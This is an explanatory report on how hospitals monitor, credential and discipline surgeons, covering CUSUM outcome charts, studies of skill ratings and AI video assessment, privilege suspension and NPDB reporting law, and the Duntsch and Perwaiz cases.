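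For the lowest-risk patients in the British data, who had a 2.5% chance of dying, a death adds 0.67 to the score and a survival subtracts 0.024, so it takes about 28 survivals to cancel one death. For a patient with a 54% risk of dying, a death adds only 0.26 and a survival subtracts 0.43, because the death of a very sick patient is weaker evidence against the surgeon.

The total cannot fall below zero. Otherwise, a surgeon with several good years could build up so much credit that the chart would be slow to show a decline. An invented run of five operations shows how the scoring works.

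| Patient's predicted risk | Outcome | Score | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | Survives | −0.024 | 0 (reset) |
| 2.5% | Dies | +0.67 | 0.67 |
| 54% | Survives | −0.43 | 0.24 |
| 54% | Dies | +0.26 | 0.50 |
| 2.5% | Survives | −0.024 | 0.48 |

The chart raises an alarm when the total reaches a limit the hospital chose in advance. Steiner and colleagues used a limit of 4.5. Starting from zero, the total would reach it after seven consecutive deaths of the lowest-risk patients. With this limit, the chart would raise a false alarm once every 9,600 patients on average. If the odds of death doubled, it would raise an alarm after an average of 215 patients. With a lower limit, the chart would detect the change sooner but raise more false alarms, and there is no generally accepted balance between the two.

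The heart centre did about 1,000 operations a year, so it could expect a false alarm roughly once in nine years and could detect a doubling in about 11 weeks. A surgeon who did 50 of these operations a year would need more than four years to reach 215 patients. Detection would take even longer for safer operations, because each survival provides less evidence about the surgeon. The CUSUM uses the available evidence efficiently, but a surgeon with few patients generates too little evidence for quick detection.

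A simpler chart adds up the difference between expected and observed deaths. Hospitals widely use a version called the variable life-adjusted display. It is easier for surgeons to read because it is measured in lives rather than logarithms, but it is slower to detect a change. When Steiner and colleagues set a chart based on this difference to the same false-alarm rate, it took an average of 485 patients to detect the doubling. The CUSUM also performed better in Woodall and Steiner's simulations.

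Both charts depend on the accuracy of the predicted risks. If surgery has become safer since researchers fitted the model, the predictions will be too high, and a surgeon's worsening results may still appear normal. Steiner and colleagues therefore ran a second chart to detect improvement, and advised re-estimating the risks if it raised an alarm. They also wanted an independent clinician to examine the deaths that triggered any alarm about worsening results. The cause might be a risk factor missing from the model, another member of the team or poor care after the operation.

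### Bristol and Shipman

Two British scandals provide a retrospective test of these methods. At the Bristol Royal Infirmary, high death rates among babies having heart surgery went unchecked for years. Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, murdered at least 215 patients, many of them older women, before his arrest in 1998.

In *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003) applied a close relative of the CUSUM to records from the Bristol and Shipman cases. With Bristol's records from 1984 to 1995, the test could have raised an alarm after publication of the 1991 national register of heart operations, which provided a comparison with other hospitals. For Shipman, the alarm would have come in either 1985 or 1997, depending on the data source and the doctors he was compared with. As a check, they also applied the test to the results of a team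 of London heart surgeons and found no significant departure from expected results.

Detecting Shipman in 1985 would have saved many lives, but *Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) reports that a patient he killed in January 1986 was his 65th victim. The health service also did not collect death rates for individual family doctors at the time, so nobody had the data needed to detect him.

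The researchers also knew in advance that they were looking for Shipman. A health service monitoring every doctor would have had to distinguish him from the others who triggered alarms. Spiegelhalter and Best describe a trial of CUSUM charts on 1,009 family doctors, using data from 1993 to 1999. Twelve doctors, including Shipman, crossed the alarm threshold. The other 11 had many patients who died in care homes, which probably explained their figures. According to evidence given to the Thirlwall Inquiry, a later public inquiry into the deaths of babies at a hospital in Chester, such an analysis would have flagged Shipman about 18 months before anyone raised concerns.

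*Following Shipman* (Aylin, Best and colleagues, 2003) used a different threshold and flagged 33 of the 1,009 doctors. At these two rates, monitoring all 27,000 family doctors in England and Wales would have produced about 320 to 880 alarms in seven years. If care-home deaths were the usual explanation, investigators could have cleared most of these alarms quickly, but so many false alarms might have made investigators less careful with a real one.

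Shipman is also unusually easy to detect with these methods because he caused so many deaths. If an operation normally has a 2% risk of death, a surgeon whose patients die at twice that rate causes one extra death for every 50 operations. The same kind of chart is more useful for a whole hospital. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* describes a system at Imperial College London that grew out of the Bristol inquiry and uses CUSUM charts to alert hospitals to high death rates for particular diagnoses and procedures.

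### Scoring the surgeon's technique

A hospital can measure a surgeon's skill directly, as a proctor does, instead of waiting for rare deaths. But a credentials committee needs to know whether higher skill scores go with better results for patients.

The best-known evidence is *Surgical skill and complication rates after bariatric surgery* (Birkmeyer, Finks and colleagues, 2013). Twenty surgeons in Michigan each submitted one video of a keyhole gastric bypass, an operation for severe obesity. At least ten other surgeons, who did not know whose work they were watching, rated each video from 1 to 5. The average ratings ranged from 2.6 to 4.8. The researchers compared the ratings with risk-adjusted results for 10,343 patients.

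| Result | Bottom quarter for skill | Top quarter for skill |
|---|---|---|
| Any complication | 14.5% | 5.2% |
| Death | 0.26% | 0.05% |
| Another operation | 3.4% | 1.6% |
| Readmission | 6.3% | 2.7% |
| Length of operation | 137 minutes | 98 minutes |

The surgeons chose their own videos and probably avoided submitting a bad performance, yet the ratings separated those with good results from those with poor ones. A single recording seems to have revealed differences between surgeons that would take years to show up in death rates. But each quartile contained only five surgeons, and the study could not establish that skill caused the whole difference in results, because more skilled surgeons might also choose patients better or work with better teams.

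Later studies broadly agree. *Association between Surgical Technical Skills and Clinical Outcomes* (Woods, Liberman and colleagues, 2023) reviewed seven studies that compared ratings of real operations with patients' results, covering 151 surgeons and 17,932 procedures. The odds of complications were 0.37 times as high for the most skilled surgeons as for the least skilled (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.66). Differences in deaths, infections and leaks were not statistically significant. *Surgeon Skill and Perioperative Outcomes in Robot-Assisted Partial Nephrectomy* studied Michigan surgeons who removed part of a kidney with a robot, and found that heavy bleeding, readmission and cancer at the edge of the removed tissue were less common among patients of more skilled surgeons.

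The link between surgeons' skill ratings and their patients' outcomes is weaker for some operations. *Evaluating the Effect of Surgical Skill on Outcomes for Laparoscopic Sleeve Gastrectomy* (Varban, Thumma and colleagues, 2019) studied 25 Michigan surgeons doing a simpler operation for obesity. Their ratings did not correlate with overall complications, although 0.24% of the top group's patients needed another operation, compared with 0.92% of the bottom group's. If an operation is simple enough, even a less skilled surgeon may rarely cause serious harm. That cannot explain why *Manual Video-Based Skill Assessment Does Not Predict Postoperative Outcomes* (Favazza, Rubinov and colleagues, 2026) found that ratings did not predict outcomes in complex robotic surgery on organs such as the pancreas and liver.

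It is also unclear how far a rating for one operation applies to another. *Surgical skill in bariatric surgery* (Varban, Greenberg and colleagues, 2016) compared surgeons' ratings for gastric bypass with their results for the simpler sleeve operation. Complication rates were 5.7% for the top quarter of surgeons and 5.5% for the bottom quarter. This supports granting and reviewing each privilege separately. But an Illinois study in Woods and colleagues' review found that surgeons who scored well on a bowel operation also had fewer complications across the rest of their work.

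Japan's society for endoscopic surgery already certifies surgeons after judges assess a video of them operating. *Clinical impact of Endoscopic Surgical Skill Qualification System* compared certified and uncertified surgeons using national records of 110,610 stomach operations and 65,717 rectal ones. After stomach surgery, certified surgeons' patients had 0.84 times the odds of a leak where the surgeon had joined the bowel. The difference in leaks after rectal surgery was smaller and not statistically significant. Deaths did not differ significantly after either operation. Certified surgeons may therefore be better, but their advantage is much smaller than the gap between the best and worst quarters of surgeons in Michigan.

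### Automated video assessment

Rating videos takes a lot of surgeons' time. At ten raters per video, a hospital with 30 surgeons would need 300 ratings to assess one operation by each. Software could score every recorded operation, including those the surgeon did not choose, without the loyalties and rivalries that affect colleagues' judgements.

*A vision transformer for decoding surgeon activity from surgical videos* linked one such system's scores to a patient outcome. The software rated how skillfully surgeons handled the needle during robotic prostate removal. When it rated a video segment as highly skilled, the patient's odds of regaining bladder control within three months were 1.31 times as high as when it did not. Combining the segments from each operation raised the estimate to 1.89, but the confidence interval ran from 0.95 to 3.76, so the data were also compatible with no effect.

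Most automated systems have not had even that test. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastrointestinal Surgery*, a November 2025 review, found 37 studies of AI for assessing or training surgeons. Only about five used material from real operations, and three tested their software at more than one centre or on outside data. Many of the others used simulators, where every surgeon faces the same task under the same lighting.

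Software is far better at recognising what a surgeon is doing than at assessing how well she does it. In *Artificial intelligence-based action recognition and skill assessment in robotic cardiac surgery simulation* (2025), 19 surgeons operated on pig tissue. The software distinguished stitching from cutting with 93% accuracy. Its accuracy in classifying surgeons as novices or experts was 79% in cross-validation but only 56% in the final result, little better than chance.

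*Multimodal Large Language Models Rate Wetlab Suturing Repeatably*, a pilot study from September 2026, found that general-purpose AI models rated stitching practice consistently but failed to detect improvement after training. A hospital that relied on such ratings might not learn whether a surgeon had improved.

A 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training*, argues that high accuracy in a laboratory does not make software's scores of surgical videos valid for credentialing. The scores might reflect the camera angle, the patient's build or the surgeon's preferred style instead of competence. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare scores with patients' results across many surgeons and hospitals. The software can score thousands of videos quickly, but collecting enough outcomes to validate those scores will take much longer.

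### Do surgeons avoid high-risk patients?

Any system that counts bad outcomes gives surgeons a reason to turn away patients who are likely to have one. Most of the evidence concerns the publication of named surgeons' results. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes a survey of New York heart surgeons in which 66% said they would be less likely to do a coronary bypass than to repair a torn aorta in a patient at equal risk. The state published results only for the bypasses. The review also cites several studies that found that high-risk patients in states with mandatory reporting had fewer operations or other procedures to restore blood flow to the heart.

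The two operations differ in more than whether their outcomes are published, which weakens the survey as evidence. A torn aorta is an emergency that usually kills without surgery, whereas some bypass patients can have other treatment. The studies of actual treatment are more persuasive, but lower rates of surgery are not always harmful, because some of the sickest patients may be better off without an operation.

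In England, by contrast, researchers found no evidence that bowel cancer surgeons began avoiding risky planned operations after the NHS started publishing surgeons' results in 2013. Deaths within 90 days fell, though this may have had other causes, such as better care after surgery. British trainee heart surgeons were still wary. In a survey by Ganeshan and Baburi (2021), *UK Trainee Cardiothoracic Surgeons' Perceptions of Public Outcome Reporting in Surgery*, most respondents opposed publication and associated it with risk aversion and gaming. However, only 17% of the 257 trainees replied, and the survey measured their opinions rather than what surgeons did.

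In principle, risk adjustment removes the incentive to refuse sicker patients if the predicted risks are right. On Steiner and colleagues' chart, an average surgeon who operates on a patient with a 54% risk of death can expect her total to fall by about 0.06, compared with less than 0.01 for a patient with a 2.5% risk. But she may know of a danger that the model omits, or may not trust the model with her career.

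Hospitals usually keep their own performance reviews confidential, so surgeons needn't fear bad publicity from them, but they still have reason to fear losing privileges. Hospitals can check whether surgeons are avoiding high-risk patients by tracking the average predicted risk of each surgeon's patients and recording which patients she declines to operate on and why. Those records would show if her complication rate had fallen because she stopped accepting emergencies.

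## How are privileges limited, suspended or revoked?

Performance data, a nurse's complaint or one unexpected death can give a hospital reason to examine a surgeon's work, but seldom enough reason to stop it. Most hospitals therefore respond in steps and require stronger evidence for more severe restrictions. If patients seem to be in immediate danger, a hospital can suspend the surgeon before investigating.

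### From a concern to a decision

Joint Commission standard MS.18.03.01 requires hospitals to have a clearly defined process for collecting, investigating and addressing concerns about a practitioner's work, and to handle those concerns uniformly. Each hospital decides the details.

| Step | Who usually orders it | Evidence | Effect on the practitioner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal correction | Department chief | A complaint or a few charts | Advice, and perhaps a note in the file |
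| FPPE for cause | Department chief or peer review committee | An incident or trend that meets a defined trigger | Colleagues watch or review certain cases |
| External review | Peer review or executive committee | Charts that local colleagues cannot judge well or impartially | Usually none while the review runs |
| Limitation of a privilege | Board, on the executive committee's recommendation | Findings from reviewed cases | Loses part of the privilege or keeps it on conditions |
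| Summary suspension | An official named in the bylaws | Signs of imminent danger to patients | Must stop at once |
| Revocation | Board, on the executive committee's recommendation | The full record, including any hearing | Loses the privilege |

Suppose two of the general surgeon's patients have leaks in the same month after bowel surgery. The chief of surgery reads both charts and finds that she did not test the join before closing. He asks her to do so in future, she agrees, and he takes no further action. This corrects an honest mistake quickly, but it relies on one person's judgement. If he keeps no note and she has another leak after he leaves, his successor may not know about the first two.

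If the charts leave the chief more concerned, he or a peer review committee can begin a focused professional practice evaluation (FPPE) for cause. Colleagues use the same methods as for a new privilege but choose cases that bear on the concern. The Joint Commission requires the medical staff to define how it will resolve performance problems and to apply those measures consistently. Without consistency, a chief could recommend suspension for a rival but only a training course for a friend with the same results.

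Sometimes the only colleagues who could judge a surgeon's cases are the surgeon's partners or competitors. The hospital can then send the charts to a surgeon elsewhere, who has no stake in local rivalries. But the hospital pays the reviewer and selects the charts. Because reviewers judge care more harshly when they know the outcome was bad, a hospital that sends only cases that turned out badly can expect an unfavourable report.

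A chief normally cannot revoke a privilege permanently. The executive committee investigates, or appoints a small group to do so, and makes a recommendation. Before the board decides, the surgeon can ask for a hearing.

### Withdrawing one procedure

Because each privilege has its own status, the board can revoke a surgeon's privilege to perform robotic bowel surgery without changing the surgeon's other privileges. The hospital must then update its roster of surgical privileges.

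A hospital can also let a surgeon keep operating under conditions. A 1997 report quoted by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky describes a hospital's concerns about a surgeon, Dr Azmat, over his complication rate and whether his operations were appropriate. He agreed to get a second opinion on his choice of patients before scheduling any elective operation. He also agreed to have a second surgeon, who could help with his technique, assist with vascular surgery and some major general operations until the hospital had completed a further review.

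Partial limits make sense when the problem is specific to a procedure. If a surgeon operates on people who do not need surgery, or comes to work drunk, withdrawing permission for one procedure will not protect patients who need other procedures.

### Summary suspension

Under Joint Commission standards, the bylaws must set out the grounds and process for both automatic and summary suspension. An automatic suspension follows from an event that anyone can verify, such as a lapsed licence, whereas a summary suspension requires someone to judge how dangerous the practitioner is. According to the NPDB guidebook chapter *Reporting Adverse Clinical Privileges Actions*, an official such as a department chair often imposes the summary suspension, and a committee such as the medical executive committee then reviews it.

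Some policies list matters of record, such as a conviction, alongside grounds that require judgment. The policy of Michigan State University's HealthTeam, as described in the federal court ruling *Satgunam v. HHS* (2023), allowed summary suspension for an immediate threat to patient safety, a state's suspension or limitation of a licence, a felony conviction, impairment, ethical misconduct or removal from practice. Two chiefs could easily disagree, for example, about whether a surgeon is an immediate threat.

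The official has to act on weaker evidence than the board would need to revoke privileges. This is reasonable for a few days, because delaying a needed suspension could kill a patient, while a surgeon suspended by mistake loses some income and is embarrassed. The harm to the surgeon grows the longer the suspension lasts, so it is important that the later review happens quickly.

### Patrick v. Burget and the 1986 Act

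Doctors who vote to remove a colleague may be removing a competitor. In 1972, Timothy Patrick, a general and vascular surgeon, joined the Astoria Clinic in Oregon and the medical staff of the only hospital in Astoria, a city of about 10,000 people. When the clinic's doctors later invited him to become a partner, he declined and set up a competing practice. Most of the hospital's medical staff were employees or partners of the clinic, and the clinic's doctors started and took part in peer review proceedings to end his privileges.

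Patrick sued under antitrust law and won. An appeals court found substantial evidence that the doctors had acted in bad faith, but threw out the verdict because it considered their review protected state regulation. In *Patrick v. Burget* (1988), the US Supreme Court disagreed because Oregon did not actively supervise such decisions, and it reinstated the damages by eight votes to none. *Peer Review Teams That Censure Doctors Can Be Sued for Damages*, in the Los Angeles Times, put them at $2.2 million. The clinic's doctors had warned that antitrust liability would discourage physicians from reviewing their colleagues. Justice Marshall, writing for the court, replied that this argument was a matter for Congress.

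While the case was in the courts, Congress passed the Health Care Quality Improvement Act of 1986, which protects hospitals and the people who take part in peer review from paying damages if the review meets certain standards. In return, hospitals must report serious actions to the NPDB. The protection does not depend on state supervision, as LSU's *Law and the Physician* (1993) points out, so it closed the gap that Patrick's case had exposed. But it applies only to actions begun on or after 14 November 1986, so it did not protect the doctors in Astoria. It also does not cover civil rights claims or stop a court from ordering a hospital to reinstate a doctor.

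Section 11112 of the U.S. Code's *Title 42* sets four conditions for immunity. The hospital must have acted:

1. in the reasonable belief that the action would further the quality of health care;
2. after a reasonable effort to obtain the facts;
3. after adequate notice and hearing procedures, or other procedures that are fair in the circumstances;
4. in the reasonable belief that the facts then known warranted the action.

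Courts presume that a hospital has met all four standards, and the doctor has to prove otherwise on the balance of the evidence. If the hospital met the standards and substantially wins, it can recover its legal costs from a doctor whose claim was frivolous, unreasonable, without foundation or in bad faith.

### The hearing

The Act describes a procedure that automatically satisfies the third condition, but it does not require hospitals to hold hearings. A hospital that departs from this procedure can still argue that its own was fair. However, the Joint Commission's standard MS.18.04.01 requires accredited hospitals to provide a fair hearing and a way to appeal.

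| | The 1986 Act | MS.18.04.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Reasons for the proposed action, and at least 30 days to request a hearing | A mechanism for scheduling hearings |
| Timing | At least 30 days between notice of the hearing and the hearing | Not specified |
| Who hears the case | An agreed arbitrator, or a hearing officer or panel not in direct economic competition with the doctor | A committee that includes impartial peers |
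| Procedure | A lawyer or other representative, a record, witnesses and cross-examination, relevant evidence, a closing written statement | Set by the hospital |
| Outcome | A written recommendation and a written decision, both with reasons | An appeal mechanism agreed with the governing body |

The Act protects the doctor better during the hearing, while the Joint Commission adds an appeal. Both let the hospital keep the final decision. In Astoria, the hospital would have had difficulty satisfying the rule against competitors without bringing in outsiders, because most of the medical staff worked for the rival clinic.

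Two exceptions let a hospital act before a hearing. It can suspend or restrict privileges for up to 14 days while it investigates whether further action is necessary. It can also suspend them immediately if failing to do so "may result in an imminent danger to the health of any individual", as long as notice and a hearing or other adequate procedures follow. The second exception has no time limit, and the word "may" means the hospital doesn't have to be certain of the danger.

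Under the Act's model procedure, the hearing takes place at least 30 days after the hospital gives notice of it, and a suspension becomes reportable once it has lasted more than 30 days. A doctor who remains suspended until the hearing will therefore almost always have a report in the NPDB before she can present her case there. She can waive the waiting period, but then she has less time to prepare.

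### What hospitals must report

42 U.S.C. § 11133 requires hospitals to report any action based on a doctor's competence or conduct that adversely affects her privileges for more than 30 days. They must also report a doctor who surrenders privileges while under investigation for possible incompetence or misconduct, or in return for the hospital not investigating. Otherwise a surgeon could resign before the executive committee voted and apply elsewhere with no report on her record. These duties cover doctors and dentists, while hospitals may choose whether to report privilege actions against nurse practitioners and other practitioners.

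The NPDB excludes decisions that do not concern competence or conduct. If a hospital requires board certification and a surgeon's certificate expires, the automatic loss of her privileges is not reportable. A refusal to grant privileges because the hospital already has too many surgeons is not reportable either. The same applies if a hospital raises its minimum number of robotic cases and a surgeon loses the privilege for falling short. This is fair to surgeons whose only failing is low volume. It also lets a hospital remove a surgeon it has doubts about without warning anyone else, although the new minimum would apply to all its robotic surgeons.

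The NPDB defines "investigation" broadly, whatever the hospital's bylaws call it. Routine reviews that apply to everyone, such as OPPE, do not count, but a formal, targeted review of one practitioner's competence does. An FPPE for cause can therefore be an investigation even if the hospital describes it as educational. If a surgeon resigns during an investigation, the hospital must report the resignation, even if she is moving for family reasons or did not know about the review. *Clinical Privileges Reporting* (Vorabhanda and West, 2019) also treats an agreement not to use privileges during an investigation as a reportable restriction.

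It can be hard to establish when an investigation began. A hospital asked Lapenta (2026), a lawyer at Horty Springer, about a doctor it had referred to its executive committee for a possible investigation. The doctor resigned the next day, before the committee had decided whether to investigate. The hospital feared that she would hurt a patient elsewhere, but did not know whether it had to report her. The NPDB defines an investigation broadly, so one might already have begun. But a hospital that reports a surrender of privileges must be able to produce evidence, such as committee minutes or a written order, that the investigation started before the doctor left.

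A hospital must report proctoring that it imposes over concerns about a surgeon's competence or conduct if, for more than 30 days, the surgeon cannot operate without the proctor's presence or approval. The NPDB also gives the example of a proctor who must agree with the surgeon about a procedure before she provides care. If the proctor only reads charts afterwards, the proctoring is not reportable because the surgeon is still practising independently. Routine proctoring of newcomers is not reportable either, even if it lasts 60 days. The NPDB's *Q&A* applies the same distinction to a rule that a surgeon may operate only with a qualified assistant. The rule is reportable if the hospital imposes it on one surgeon because of her performance, but not if it applies to all new surgeons.

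Hospitals often require proctoring for a set number of cases rather than days. In 2017 a federal court found one such restriction not reportable because it was unclear whether it would take more than 30 days. The NPDB appears to have revised its guidebook in response, according to AHRA's *The National Practitioner Data Bank Guidebook Provides Clarity on Reportable Events*. Since October 2018, whether a restriction is reportable has depended only on how long it actually lasts. A busy surgeon might complete five proctored cases in a week and avoid a report, while a surgeon who operates twice a month would be reported for the same requirement. The rule also gives hospitals a reason to choose chart review over direct observation.

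A hospital that substantially fails to report can lose its immunity for three years. The government must first investigate, give the hospital a chance to correct the failure, and offer it a hearing.

### Challenging a report

Christen Hoedt, an orthopaedic surgeon, started work at Vanderbilt Wilson County Hospital in Tennessee in June 2021. The hospital soon became concerned that his infection rate was higher than his peers' and the national average. On 16 March 2022 one of his patients died unexpectedly after surgery, and the hospital suspended him the next day. Two weeks later the executive committee recommended permanently revoking his privileges. Hoedt asked for a hearing, which the hospital scheduled for September, six months after the suspension. The hospital reported him to the NPDB in July, before the scheduled hearing.

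The hearing never took place. In mediation, Hoedt agreed to a proctoring programme that could last until March 2023. If he completed it, the hospital would end its investigation and reinstate him, and he would then resign and not reapply. He finished the programme by early October, and the hospital restored his privileges. He then asked for the reports to be voided, arguing among other things that the hospital had in effect cancelled the suspension.

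The U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee rejected Hoedt's arguments in *Hoedt v. Vanderbilt University* (2025). A hospital must void its report if it vacates a suspension, for example because a hearing panel finds it unjustified. Here the hospital had lifted the suspension after Hoedt completed the programme, rather than vacating it, so the report had to stay in place and be updated. Hoedt also claimed that he was really suspended because of the patient's death, not his infection rate. The court saw no contradiction between the two reasons, and the hospital's letters and minutes matched its report.

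The court did not decide whether Hoedt was a poor surgeon, and neither did the Department of Health and Human Services, which runs the NPDB and had already reviewed his complaint. The department checks only whether the hospital had to report an action and whether the report accurately describes that action and the hospital's reasons for it. It does not consider whether the process was fair to the doctor. An infection rate from nine months' work could easily be high by chance, and a hearing was Hoedt's best opportunity to test whether his was. By settling, he regained his privileges but gave up the chance of a finding that would have cleared his record. He could still add his own response to the report.

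A second ruling shows how little this review covers. Surgeon Habib Bhutta let his privileges at Howard County General Hospital in Maryland expire while he was under investigation for possible misconduct, and the hospital reported him to the NPDB. In December 2025 a federal court upheld the NPDB's decision to keep the report. According to Bloomberg Law's *US Physician Quality Clearinghouse Beats Adverse Report Claims* (2025), the court held that the NPDB did not have to consider whether the hospital had followed its own bylaws.

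Adam Brook, a surgeon reported to the National Practitioner Data Bank (NPDB) for resigning while under investigation, fought his report in court from 2012 to 2023. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled against him in *Brook v. Rogers* (2023). In his *Doe v. Rodgers Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (2023), he argued to the Supreme Court that a report is a "career-ender" because hospitals across the country refuse to hire doctors who have one. The NPDB's guidebook, however, describes its reports as a flag for further checking, not as proof of incompetence. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case. Epstein Becker Green's *SCOTUS Lets National Practitioner Data Bank Safeguards Stand* treats this as effectively confirming that the present safeguards are constitutional, but a refusal to hear a case does not decide that question.

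Doctors sometimes succeed in getting reports removed from the National Practitioner Data Bank (NPDB). In *Savu v. U.S.* (2023), a federal court gave the Department of Veterans Affairs three days to void its report on a doctor and seven to ensure that the NPDB had removed every reference to him. The court did not direct the order at the NPDB itself.

### "Sham peer review"

Critics call it "sham peer review" when a hospital or its doctors use the proceedings to get rid of a competitor, a critic or a whistleblower. The surgeon in *Patrick v. Burget* (1988) won his case before the protection of the Health Care Quality Improvement Act applied. *Poliner v. Texas Health Systems* (2008) shows how much harder such cases became to win.

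Lawrence Poliner was a cardiologist at Presbyterian Hospital in Dallas. In May 1998, after he missed a completely blocked artery in one patient, his department chair asked him to stop working in the cardiac catheterisation laboratory during an investigation, or face suspension. He agreed, and six cardiologists reviewed 44 of his cases and judged the care substandard in 29. The hospital then suspended his privileges there. Five months later, a hearing panel recommended restoring them, but also found that the suspension had been justified on the evidence available at the time.

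Poliner sued, and the trial judge held that the Act protected the suspension itself, which left only the 29 days before it, when he had stopped under pressure. The jury awarded him about $366 million. The judge reduced the award, and in 2008 a federal appeals court overturned it. The appeals court held that the doctors had acted on a belief that was reasonable given what they knew, and that it did not matter whether they were right or had bad motives. It added that doctors can still ask a court to stop a malicious review.

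In 2007 the American Medical Association investigated misconduct in peer review and found that it is easy to allege but rarely proved in court. In its survey, 15% of doctors were aware of misuse or abuse. Neither finding establishes how common abuse is, because many doctors may have heard of the same few cases, and the number of proven cases depends heavily on what the law requires a doctor to prove.

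Opponents of the Act reply that immunity keeps that number low. A doctor must overcome the presumption in the hospital's favour, and evidence of malice does not help much if the charts contain enough real faults. Reviewers disagree so often about the quality of care that a committee determined to find faults could probably find some in most doctors' charts. A South Dakota case offers some support for this view. According to Mid-Atlantic Health Law TOPICS's *Hospital Immunity for Data Bank Filings*, Huron Regional Medical Center failed to claim immunity in time, and an appeals court upheld a million-dollar verdict against it over a report to the NPDB. One case cannot show how many claims immunity has blocked, but it suggests that some fail for reasons other than their merits.

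Doctors have a better chance of winning in court when the hospital skipped the hearing process altogether. In 2008 the medical staff of a public hospital in Las Vegas suspended an obstetrician, Richard Chudacoff, without notice or a hearing. A federal judge found that this violated his constitutional right to due process, which binds public hospitals but generally not private ones.

Unsafe surgeons also have a motive to call a review a sham, and few colleagues would volunteer to judge them without immunity. A hospital can reduce the risk of abuse without weakening immunity by using outside reviewers, hiding the surgeon's identity from them where possible, and keeping competitors out of both the investigation and the hearing. The Act requires none of these steps, although its model procedure keeps direct competitors off the hearing panel.

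### Illness and impairment

A surgeon may perform badly because she is depressed, drinks too much or has developed a tremor. The Joint Commission's standard MS.18.05.01 requires a process for managing practitioners' health that is separate from discipline. Practitioners can refer themselves, and colleagues can refer them in confidence. The medical staff assesses whether the concern is credible and sends the practitioner for diagnosis and treatment. It monitors her and the safety of her patients until rehabilitation is complete, and periodically afterwards if necessary.

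The main argument for this separation is that people hide an illness if admitting it could end their careers. A surgeon who expects treatment might report her drinking before she harms anyone, or a nurse might report it. Peer reviewers are also poorly placed to diagnose the cause of a surgeon's mistakes, and a treatable illness calls for a different response than a lack of skill.

Confidentiality ends when patients are at risk. Those who run the health process must report unsafe care to medical staff leaders and initiate action if the practitioner fails to complete rehabilitation. The hospital can then restrict or suspend her privileges as it could anyone else's. It must report a qualifying action to the NPDB even if she enters treatment as a result, but the report should not mention the treatment.

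Under these rules, surgeons benefit from seeking help early. If a surgeon gives up her privileges to get treatment before an investigation of her work begins, the hospital has nothing to report. Once an investigation has started, the same decision counts as a surrender and goes on her record.

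## Why do unsafe practitioners keep privileges or obtain new ones elsewhere?

Hospitals can stop an unsafe surgeon and must by law report serious restrictions to the NPDB, yet some surgeons have harmed patients for years, at one hospital or at several in turn. In the best-known cases, colleagues recognised the danger early, but their hospitals did not act on the warnings or did not pass them on.

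### Christopher Duntsch in Texas

*A Surgeon So Bad It Was Criminal* (2018), by Laura Beil for the news organisation ProPublica, reconstructs the case of the neurosurgeon Christopher Duntsch. In 2011 Baylor Regional Medical Center at Plano, near Dallas, took him on just after he finished his training in Tennessee and gave him an advance of $600,000. Prosecutors later found that he had done fewer than 100 operations during that training, compared with about 1,000 for a typical neurosurgery resident. His degrees and licence were genuine, so checking them could not reveal his inexperience, but a careful look at his case log might have.

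Other surgeons noticed within months. One who assisted Duntsch in December 2011 tried to stop him during the operation and afterwards refused to work with him. In February 2012 Duntsch operated on a friend, Jerry Summers, who woke up unable to move his arms or legs. Duntsch stopped operating for a few weeks and then returned. In March his patient Kellie Martin bled to death after a routine back operation.

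The hospital reviewed his cases and decided he should go, but it let him resign. He left in April with a lawyer-negotiated letter stating that all areas of concern were closed and that the hospital had never restricted or suspended his privileges. According to Beil, the hospital did not have to report him to the NPDB because his departure was technically voluntary and his leave had lasted less than 31 days. A resignation during an investigation is reportable, so it mattered that the letter described the concerns as closed.

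In July 2012 Dallas Medical Center gave Duntsch temporary privileges. Surgeons who have lost privileges involuntarily are normally ineligible for them, but officially he had not lost any. Within days one patient, Floella Brown, had a fatal stroke after he damaged an artery in her neck, and another, Mary Efurd, could no longer walk. Robert Henderson, the surgeon who repaired Efurd's spine, found the work so bad that he sent Duntsch's photograph to the Tennessee programme to check whether Duntsch was an impostor.

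Dallas Medical Center ended Duntsch's privileges in less than a week. Henderson complained to the Texas Medical Board, but Duntsch found other places to operate, and the board did not suspend his licence until June 2013. By then he had operated on 37 patients in the Dallas area and injured 33 of them, two of whom died. In 2017 a jury convicted him of injuring Efurd, and he received a life sentence.

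Outcome data usually cannot identify a bad surgeon quickly, but one surgeon's 37 operations resulted in 33 injuries, a rate high enough to recognize without statistical analysis. Peers who watched him operate recognized early that he was unsafe. Baylor removed him from its own operating rooms without warning the next hospital, and the licensing board took almost a year to act.

### Javaid Perwaiz in Virginia

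Duntsch moved between hospitals, whereas Javaid Perwaiz, an obstetrician and gynaecologist, kept his privileges at one hospital for decades. In 2020 a federal jury convicted him of 52 counts of fraud and false statements, and a judge later sentenced him to 59 years in prison. He had persuaded women to have hysterectomies and other surgery they did not need by telling them they had cancer or might get it. He had also backdated sterilisation consent forms to get around a 30-day waiting period, and induced labour early so that babies would be born on days when he was at the hospital.

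In January 2025 federal prosecutors charged the hospital itself, Chesapeake Regional Medical Center. They alleged that it gave Perwaiz privileges in 1984 despite knowing that another local hospital had ended his privileges there for unnecessary surgery, and that it kept him on after he pleaded guilty to tax crimes in 1996. They also alleged that insurers and government programmes paid the hospital about $18.5 million for his procedures between 2010 and 2019. *Lawyers in massive Perwaiz lawsuit fight for hospital documents* (Holly, 2026) reports that lawyers for his former patients have since said a whistleblower warned the hospital about him in 1996. If these allegations are right, the hospital's credentialing found the relevant facts, but the hospital granted and renewed his privileges anyway.

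Prosecutors rarely charge a whole hospital with a crime (Wang, 2026, *Chesapeake Regional faces fraud charges*), and a conviction could have put this one's future at risk. Instead, on 23 October 2026, the hospital accepted its role in Perwaiz's crimes and signed a deferred prosecution agreement (Hagen, 2026, *Chesapeake Regional Medical Center reaches agreement with prosecutors*). Under such an agreement, prosecutors put the charges on hold and normally drop them if the defendant meets the terms. More than 1,000 former patients are still suing the hospital. Five days after the agreement, a judge let their consumer protection claims go forward (Holly, 2026, *Consumer protection claims move forward in Chesapeake Regional civil lawsuit*).

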